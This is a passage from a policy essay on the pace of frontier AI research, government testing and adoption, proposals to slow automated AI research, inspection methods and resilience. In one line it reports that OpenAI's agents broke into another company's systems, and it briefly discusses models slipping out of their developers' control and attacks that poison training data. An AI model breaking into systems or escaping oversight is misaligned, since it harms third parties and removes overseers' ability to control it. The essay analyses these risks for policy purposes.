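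In August 2026 he was still urging the Pentagon to expand its testing teams. He wants staff who attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, by corrupting their training data or fooling their sensors. He also wants ranges where units can crash drones during routine practice. He thinks trials by soldiers may be enough for cheap drones with narrow uses.

The claim that more testing speeds up adoption is plausible, but his evidence for it is thin. The captain who put off an AI update during the fighting off Yemen lacked training and doctrine, and a longer test programme might not have changed his mind. The case for testing high-end weapons is strong even if testing slows adoption.

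### What happens if agencies wait for a crisis

Vaintrob argues that slow adoption now makes reckless adoption later more likely. Pressure to automate will keep growing, and after a crisis or an embarrassing failure an agency may try to catch up all at once. The agency would have little time for testing and few staff who understood the technology. It would also have less bargaining power if fewer companies were at the frontier by then.

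If progress runs at 29 points a year, an agency that updates its models annually takes on 29 points of new capability with each update, while one that waits three years takes on 87. Later models will probably also act more independently, so mistakes in setting them up could do more harm.

One objection to early adoption is that it creates dependence, and Vaintrob accepts much of this. Officials who get used to AI may stop noticing its risks and may want to automate more than they can safely manage. A government that relies on a few AI companies may find it harder to regulate them. Other countries could also see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

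The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that dependence is manageable while several suppliers have similar models. Removing Claude took seven months, but the Pentagon's work continued. The risk of dependence is a good reason to use several suppliers and keep enough expert staff to check their products, but not a very good reason to wait, since an agency that adopts in a panic will probably depend on its supplier even more.

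Vaintrob favours measures that improve both speed and safety, such as standard contract terms, better data systems and letting one agency reuse another's security approval. Some of this has happened. For example, GSA issued a standard clause for AI contracts in the autumn. She wants only a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they matter most.

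She also recommends preparing for a rush in case it comes anyway. AI experts outside government could form emergency teams that agencies could borrow, and draw up short lists of mistakes to avoid. The US Tech Force could supply some of these people, though it recruits them to fill ordinary vacancies.

### Pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026) included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than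 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories said they wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the request was too vague and proposed a conditional version. Government and industry would agree in advance on which kinds of automated research were dangerous and on thresholds for action, such as a certain rate of improvement, an AI that could efficiently break a widely used form of encryption, or a certain amount of harm from models that were no longer under control. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety research, to society's defences, or to spreading the use of existing models by running them for customers and building applications.

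Moving resources from AI research to diffusion could slow progress and shorten the adoption delay. The Pentagon, for example, is short of computing power, and a company could move chips from research to running models for soldiers. But extra computing power would not help an agency that was still waiting for a contract.

The conditional version also wouldn't necessarily keep the gap at its present size. Fist and colleagues would accept progress much faster than today's, but they want to prevent leaps like the one Anthropic made with Mythos from happening every week or every day. In August they didn't think automation justified any slowdown yet.

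Amodei went further a month later, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down now so that work on preventing risks could keep up. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) says Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed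 the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The 14-day wait will barely slow research, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old one equals 11.7 days with the new one, so the company loses only 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 15. The main benefit of the wait is time to test a model before it is used to develop its successor. The training delay matters more, because six weeks at 29 points a year equals about 3.3 points, unless the researchers make up the lost time.

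Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, first compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He is right that the commitment is tiny for someone who thinks the danger is extreme. It might still be useful as a trial run for a legal requirement, but a company can drop a voluntary rule whenever it becomes inconvenient.

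### Rivals, verification and lost benefits

The most common objection to pacing is that China would catch up. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months. They think the United States could extend it to more than two years in the best case, with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). American companies could then slow down and still stay ahead. A longer lead might give the United States more leverage in negotiations, as they argue, but it might also make China less willing to accept limits that would keep it behind.

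In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with American rules and seeking an international agreement later. They argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. That is true, but slowing American companies wouldn't slow the progress China makes through its own research.

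Any agreement would need a way to catch cheats. Fist and colleagues describe several methods, none of them mature. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which looks different when it is training a model and when it is running one. Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of a company's computing jobs and compare the results with its reports. If a company hid 100 forbidden jobs and inspectors re-ran 3% of all jobs, their chance of catching at least one would be:

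1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A few checks could be a strong deterrent, as with tax audits. But they have to be drawn from all data centres, including any that a country hasn't declared, and the inspectors have to recognise a forbidden job when they see one. That is especially hard for automated research, because power readings don't show whether an AI agent is writing a customer's website or the code for the next frontier model. Fist and colleagues concede that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows a kind of training only if its purpose is to make models safer.

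By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on these methods. Without better methods, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down data centres, and pacing AI development would in practice mean pausing it. Rules within one country are easier to enforce because courts can punish companies that break them.

Slowing AI down could also delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei takes this objection seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. Fist and colleagues reply that moving resources to applications might bring many of the benefits sooner. They worry more about a panicked response, such as the federal ban on new data centres that some members of Congress have proposed. The ban would slow research, but also leave hospitals and agencies with less computing power to run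 existing models.

### Seeing new models sooner

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main centre for testing AI, has become weaker just as companies have begun to automate more of their research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News'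 *AP sources* (2026).

Fist and colleagues had recommended almost the opposite. They want Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, 184 staff and enough autonomy to place its own people inside AI companies. The $84 million is about 0.3% of the nearly $30 billion the Pentagon has requested for computing infrastructure, so cost is hardly the obstacle.

Governments and the public have several ways to learn about new models, and each leaves something out:

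| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What companies can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing centre | Public models and any that companies share | Internal models they don't share |
| Federal early access | A model for about 30 days before others get it | What the model did inside the company before then |
| California and New York laws | Companies' published safety plans, including for internal models | How far they have automated their research |
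| Evaluators inside companies | Staff, internal data and some unreleased results | Whatever they redact or leave out of the agreed scope |

The early-access programme comes from an executive order of June 2026. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, it gives defenders a head start on attackers, but it is much less useful for following automated research. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the government first sees it after two months. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

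Evaluators inside companies can see more. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes assessments by METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

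This is a real improvement, but the companies still choose who examines them. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they wouldn't depend on the companies. Redactions are also a serious limitation, since the most informative parts of METR's autumn findings never became public. Government evaluators could in principle read such material without publishing it, which is the best argument for placing some of them inside companies.

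Existing laws require much less. Neither California's law nor New York's would have forced OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, would make companies report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a Democratic majority. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that an industry-backed group is already lobbying for new rules.

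### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience over restricting the technology, because many separate defences don't all fail when one powerful model leaks. Fist and colleagues also favour resilience, and argue that better defences would raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary.

Operation Patchlight, a proposed three-year national effort, would give defenders AI tools and free computing power to fix flaws in open-source software. Another proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. This could remove whole classes of flaws without anyone having to find each one.

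To defend against biological attacks, Fist and colleagues want companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. They also propose spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients, stockpiling respirators, and testing ways to clean indoor air. Respirators and clean air work against new diseases even before scientists have identified them, which they must do before they can develop a vaccine.

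Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress stalled, since criminals already exploit flaws in software and people already catch flu. But they may come too late for the next wave of attacks. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be widely using models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare, and that time is nearly up. They also cite an estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, which would mean about seven doublings during a three-year programme.

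Resilience also depends on how quickly organisations install software fixes. It would help less if a company lost control of its own model. Secure networks would limit what the model could do outside the company, but they wouldn't restore the company's control of the machines running the model.

### Where the two camps really conflict

Both camps can accept better testing, more technical staff in government, more openness from companies and stronger defences, which would be useful under either forecast. They could probably also agree to prepare for pacing. Fist and colleagues point out that much of the dispute is about how far automation can speed up AI progress, so concrete thresholds might allow a compromise. Someone who thinks a dangerous acceleration will never happen loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

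It is hard to decide what the threshold should measure. A rule based on a doubling of speed might already apply to Anthropic, by METR's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that higher benchmark scores haven't hurt anyone. They could more easily accept a threshold based on actual harm. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would think it came far too late, because they expect the last stages of automation to happen quickly and mostly inside a company.

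The camps also disagree about how much harm a wrong decision would do. An international slowdown would require governments to track most of the world's advanced chips, and probably to restrict the most capable open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls concentrate power, and would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The forecasters think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid losing control of superintelligence. More evidence could narrow this disagreement, but a threshold low enough to give warning of a real explosion will sometimes stop harmless research.
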